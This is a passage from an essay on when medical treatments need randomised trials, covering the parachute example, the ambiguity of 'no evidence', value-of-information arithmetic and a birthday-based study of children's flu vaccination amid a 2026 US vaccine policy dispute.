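| Too large for bias? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short, verified mechanism? | Yes | Yes | Partly, it removes plaque | Partly, it lowers blood pressure | No |
| Outcome that matters? | Survival | Survival | Tooth loss does, plaque doesn't | Stroke does, blood pressure doesn't | Partly, if judged by test scores |
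| Free of offsetting harm? | Nearly | No, but the harm is quick to show | Nearly | Uncertain | Uncertain, it takes time from other lessons |
| Trial needed? | No | No | Only for strong claims | Yes | Yes |

A treatment can be accepted without a trial even if it doesn't meet every criterion. Doctors still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work, but ether's effect was so fast and large that they didn't need to. They still need to ask about outcomes and harms. Encainide and flecainide quickly suppressed irregular heartbeats, so a doctor who asked only whether the drugs had an effect would have approved them.

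Doctors did not need a trial to know that patients with type 1 diabetes did better with insulin than without it, but they did need one to learn how best to use it. Before insulin became available in 1922, children with the disease usually died within a year or two. Insulin brought their blood sugar down within hours, and some who were close to death recovered. It can also push blood sugar dangerously low, but the signs appear quickly and sugar reverses them. These quick effects did not show how tightly to control blood sugar over a lifetime, because damage to the eyes and kidneys takes years to appear. In a trial of 1,441 patients, published in 1993, tight control greatly reduced eye damage but made severe episodes of low blood sugar about three times as common.

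Flossing does badly in the table, but people don't need to wait for a trial before flossing, because it is inexpensive and does almost no harm. If it doesn't help, they lose a few minutes a week. Trials have mostly measured plaque and bleeding gums over weeks or months, so a health authority that wants to tell people that flossing saves teeth needs better evidence.

### Is disagreement a sign that a trial is needed?

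In the 2007 online discussion that proposed the accidental parachute trial, one contributor saw a flaw in using the parachute paper to defend a disputed treatment. If doctors adopt a doubtful operation without a trial, supporters of a second doubtful operation can fairly ask for the same exemption, and the weaker the evidence for the first operation, the stronger their case. The parachute example is funny because parachutes are far more certain to work than any disputed treatment, but for the same reason, people can exempt parachutes from trials without having to exempt anything else.

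A dispute about whether a treatment works is some evidence that the treatment isn't like a parachute. Suppose there are 100 treatments, of which 60 plainly work and 40 are uncertain. If specialists dispute three of the plain ones and 30 of the uncertain ones, then 30 of the 33 disputed treatments (91%) are uncertain. But a dispute is good evidence only if the specialists have good reasons for their doubts. If a publicity campaign stirs up disputes about another 27 treatments that plainly work, a dispute raises the chance that a treatment is uncertain only from 40% to 50%, because just 30 of the 60 disputed treatments are uncertain.

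Tobacco companies ran such a campaign for decades. A 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, stated that "doubt is our product". R. A. Fisher, who disputed that smoking causes lung cancer, was a paid consultant to the industry, though he seems to have believed what he said. Doubt can also be sincere but uninformed. For example, a parent who has never seen a child with measles may wonder whether the vaccine is worth having.

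Freedman's version of equipoise partly deals with this by counting only disagreement among competent experts, but each side in a medical dispute tends to think the other incompetent. I think it is more useful to ask doubters which of the six criteria a treatment fails. Doctors who questioned stents for narrowed kidney arteries could answer that blood pressure varies by itself and that the reported improvements lacked a fair comparison group. Someone who doubts parachutes could not name a criterion they fail. We should ask believers the same question, because experts can agree on a practice that nobody has tested, as they broadly did about putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

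### What can "no evidence" mean?

Doubters often say there is "no evidence" for a treatment. In December 2021 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that science writers use this phrase to mean two very different things. Reason's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (2021) quotes him as saying that it can mean either that a claim is very likely true "but we haven't checked yet", or that solid evidence has shown it to be false.

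*The Trouble With 'No Evidence'* (CAV, 2021) repeats some of Alexander's examples from the pandemic. People read that there was no evidence the coronavirus passed from person to person, and a month later learned that it commonly did. They then read that there was no evidence 45,000 people had died of complications from vaccines. The second statement was meant as a firm denial, but readers who remembered the first had little reason to be reassured. Alexander's post also mentions parachutes, for which there is "no evidence" in the same sense as in the first statement.

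Doctors can confuse the two meanings as well. *"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* summarises an account by a man whose relative had done well on chemotherapy and wondered whether more of it might kill any remaining cancer. The doctor said there was no evidence it would help. The man asked whether many studies had found no benefit, or whether there were too few studies to tell. The doctor did not understand the difference.

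Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes the difference exact. When researchers report no benefit, the odds that a treatment works change like this:

New odds = old odds × (chance of that report if it works ÷ chance of that report if it is useless)

Suppose we start out 70% sure that a treatment works, and that a trial of a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit.

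| What happened | Multiply the odds by | New chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran a trial | 1 | 70% |
| A small trial, with a 20% chance of detecting the benefit, found none | 0.80/0.975 = 0.82 | 66% |
| A large trial, with a 90% chance of detecting the benefit, found none | 0.10/0.975 = 0.10 | 19% |

A journalist could describe all three situations as "no evidence", but only the large trial gives us much reason to change our minds. The trial in which people jumped from a parked aircraft had no chance of detecting a benefit, so it should not change our belief in parachutes. In a post for a Cochrane blog, Burton advises readers to be wary when researchers write that a treatment "did not work", because they have often only failed to show that it did.

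Alexander's follow-up, *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, describes how forecasters responded after the Financial Times reported a study that found no evidence that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that it was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, then rose to 80%. The initial fall reduced the odds from about 2.6 to 1.7, a factor of about 1.5, so forecasters treated the study as only weak evidence against the claim.

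*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* states that if seeing something would make a claim more likely, not seeing it must make the claim less likely. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* argues that a claim nobody has investigated should keep its original probability, using the example of Bigfoot, the legendary ape of North American forests. If explorers search and find nothing, we have a reason to doubt that Bigfoot exists, but if nobody has searched, we have learned nothing. One reader objected that people might have seen Bigfoot without looking for it, so even the lack of chance sightings counts a little against its existence.

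The reader's objection matters in medicine. A century of parachute use is strong evidence that parachutes work, because jumpers would have noticed without a study if they didn't. Doctors wouldn't notice if the stroke drug were useless, so even decades of satisfied prescribing would be almost no evidence that it works.

### Do demands for trials protect the status quo?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in January 2022 that treating untested ideas as false favours whatever is already being done. He points out that nobody can randomly assign monetary policies to countries. A welfare programme might slowly erode the stigma against idleness across a whole society, and a pilot scheme in one city would miss that. Anyone who respects only randomised trials must therefore call almost every radical change unscientific.

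Caplan then argues that enthusiasts for trials can't justify their scepticism about untested changes by their own standard, because no randomised trial has shown that such changes usually fail. If they instead claim to have no opinion about untested changes, he asks why they bother with trials. He thinks science rests on common sense, and that it is common sense to use trials for very narrow questions and to treat them as one source of evidence among many for bigger ones.

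A reader named Oskar Mathiasen replied that we can rank treatments by how well we expect them to work. Those that passed a trial come first, untested ones come next, and those that failed come last. Someone who accepts this ranking has a good reason to run trials but no reason to assume that everything untested fails. Another reader noted that most drug candidates fail and that many older drugs did badly when researchers tested them. That record justifies some scepticism about untested drugs, even though the record itself didn't come from a randomised trial. Caplan agrees that it is often right to dismiss people who promote untested drugs. His objection applies much more strongly to economists who would ignore everything known about economic growth because nobody can randomise it.

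Bernstein (2020) made a similar complaint about the World Health Organization early in the pandemic. He joked that the rules of evidence-based medicine required it to recommend against parachutes for healthy skydivers until somebody produced clear evidence for them. He was right that inaction needs evidence too. But demands for trials can also threaten the status quo. People who asked for trials of kidney stents and hormone replacement were asking doctors to justify what they already did.

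### What is a trial worth?

We can estimate how much a trial would improve our decisions, instead of favouring either action or inaction. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) describes this method, called value-of-information analysis. It values a study by how much it reduces the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net benefit.

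The numbers in this example are invented. There is a 70% chance that a new treatment saves two patients in every 100 and a 30% chance that it kills one in every 100. Without it, 10% of patients die. Doctors could run a trial with 2,000 patients, half of them treated, before deciding whether to treat the next 100,000.

| Policy | Expected lives saved among 100,000 later patients |
|---|---|
| Never use the treatment | 0 |
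| Use it without a trial | 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Learn the truth for certain, then decide | 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 |
| Run the trial, then use it unless more treated patients died | about 1,250 |
| Run the trial, then use it only if the benefit is statistically significant | about 470 |

Knowing for certain whether the treatment is harmful would save 300 more lives on average than using it straight away, because there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and doctors would then avoid 1,000 deaths by not using it. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that no real study can be worth more than this.

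The trial is worth about half as much because its result can be wrong by chance. If the treatment works, there is about a 94.5% chance that no more patients in the trial die with it than without it, so doctors rightly adopt it. If it is harmful, there is still about a 24% chance that they adopt it. The expected saving is 0.7 × 0.945 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 0.244 × 1,000, or about 1,250 lives, which is 150 more than without a trial.

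However, the 1,000 patients in the comparison group go without a treatment that would be expected to save 11 of them. The trial is still clearly worth running if no other patients have to wait for it. If others do have to wait, 1.1 more deaths are expected for every 100 who go untreated, so the delay would outweigh the gain if doctors withheld the treatment from more than about 12,500 people outside the trial.

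The last row of the table shows how much harm the confusion over "no evidence" can do. A trial of this size has only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, even if the treatment saves two patients in 100. Doctors who take any other result as a reason to refuse the treatment would save about 470 lives, far fewer than if they had never run the trial.

As doctors become surer that the treatment works, the trial becomes less valuable. Once they are more than about 98% sure, even a trial that always gave the right answer would lead to more deaths in its comparison group than it later prevented. But the leaders of clinical trials were often very confident and often wrong, so a doctor's feeling of being 98% sure should not, by itself, be treated as a 98% chance that the treatment works.

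We can do the same calculation for parachutes. Suppose a parachute saves 99 people in 100, but allow a one in a million chance that we are mistaken and it kills one in 100. For 100,000 later jumpers, knowing for certain would save, on average, 0.000001 × 1,000 lives, or one-thousandth of a life. In the trial's comparison group, 1,000 people would jump without parachutes and about 990 would die unnecessarily. The trial would save as many lives as it lost only if its result guided about 99 billion later jumps.

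This method still relies on intuition, since somebody has to estimate the 70%. An enthusiast can enter 99.9% and conclude that no trial is needed, but he then has to defend that number, and colleagues can compare it with how often similar treatments have worked.

### Birthdays and the children's flu vaccine

In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending an annual flu vaccine for every American child and left the choice to parents and doctors. Worsham and Jena (2026) report in *Clinical Trials Aren't the Only Way to Know if Flu Shots Work* that the health department partly justified overturning the existing policy by citing a lack of randomised trials in children. A federal court blocked the change in March, but the case continues. President Trump then signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

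Researchers had already run many trials. A Cochrane review published in 2018 found that the standard injected vaccine reduced flu from about 30% to 11% among children aged 2 to 16. The department's point about recent evidence was stronger, because flu viruses and vaccines change every year and an old trial can't show how well this year's vaccine works. Ordinary observational studies can also be confounded, since careful parents may both vaccinate their children and protect them in other ways.

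A new trial every year would be slow and expensive, and it would leave half the children unprotected. Christopher Worsham and Anupam Jena, both doctors, used children's birthdays instead. Young American children tend to have a check-up around their birthday. A child born in October can get the new season's vaccine at that visit, but a child born in July usually needs a separate trip, which many families never make. Birth month therefore works rather like a lottery. It is also harder to manipulate than Fibiger's admission days, because nobody can change when a child was born.

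The researchers used insurance records for children aged two to five in five flu seasons between 2016 and 2023. CIDRAP's *Kids with summer birthdays are more likely to get the flu* gives the figures for 2022–23:

| | Autumn birthdays | Summer birthdays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 50.8% | 38.3% | 12.5 points |
| Diagnosed with flu | 7.0% | 8.4% | 1.4 points |

Most children's birthdays did not affect whether they were vaccinated, so the 1.4-point gap understates the benefit. The correction is the same as for mask trials in which many people ignored their assignment. Dividing 1.4 by 12.5 gives about 11 fewer diagnosed cases for every 100 extra children vaccinated (10.9 from the unrounded figures), or one case prevented for every nine children. The estimates for the five seasons ranged from 9.3 to 14.3 fewer cases per 100.

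The calculation is valid only if birthdays affect flu through vaccination alone. Children born in autumn might, for example, see doctors at different times or mix with different classmates. The researchers checked by comparing diagnoses of four other kinds of infection that the vaccine does not prevent, including colds and stomach viruses. Contemporary Pediatrics' *New evidence backs pediatric flu vaccination efficacy* (2026) reports no meaningful differences, which makes the most obvious alternative explanations unlikely.

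The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Insurance records miss some vaccinations, and the researchers argue that this should cause little bias because it affects both groups of children alike. But if the records miss a quarter of vaccinations in each group, the true gap in vaccination is a third wider than it looks, and the benefit per 100 vaccinated children falls from 10.9 to about 8.2. The published estimate gives some reason to suspect this. If every child faced the same risk, it would mean that the vaccine prevented about 87% of diagnosed flu, compared with 63% in the older trials. With a quarter of vaccinations missing, the figure would be about 65%. Missing flu cases, by contrast, make the vaccine seem to prevent fewer infections than it does.

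The result also applies only to children whose vaccination depended on when their birthday fell. Children whose parents would always or never have them vaccinated may have a different risk. Even with these limits, the study is much better evidence than a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and researchers can repeat it each year using existing records.

The CDC had also cited a lack of evidence that the vaccine prevents serious illness and death. The birthday method can't settle whether it prevents deaths, because flu deaths are too rare. In the 2024–25 season, 280 American children died of flu. If six unvaccinated children in a million die in a season and the vaccine prevents 80% of those deaths, a randomised trial would need about 2.5 million children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

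For deaths, then, the choice is between observational evidence and none. CIDRAP's *Estimated US flu vaccine efficacy against death in kids 80%* describes a study by CDC researchers, who used death records and vaccination surveys from eight seasons and estimated that the vaccine was 80% effective. That is a fivefold difference in risk, with an E-value of 9.5. Careful parenting would need a remarkably strong effect to explain the whole difference, though it could easily explain some of it.

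The argument has continued despite the evidence. In September 2026, American medical groups issued their own advice to get vaccinated (PBS News, *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations*, 2026). Later that month, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the CDC's process for making vaccine recommendations had stalled.
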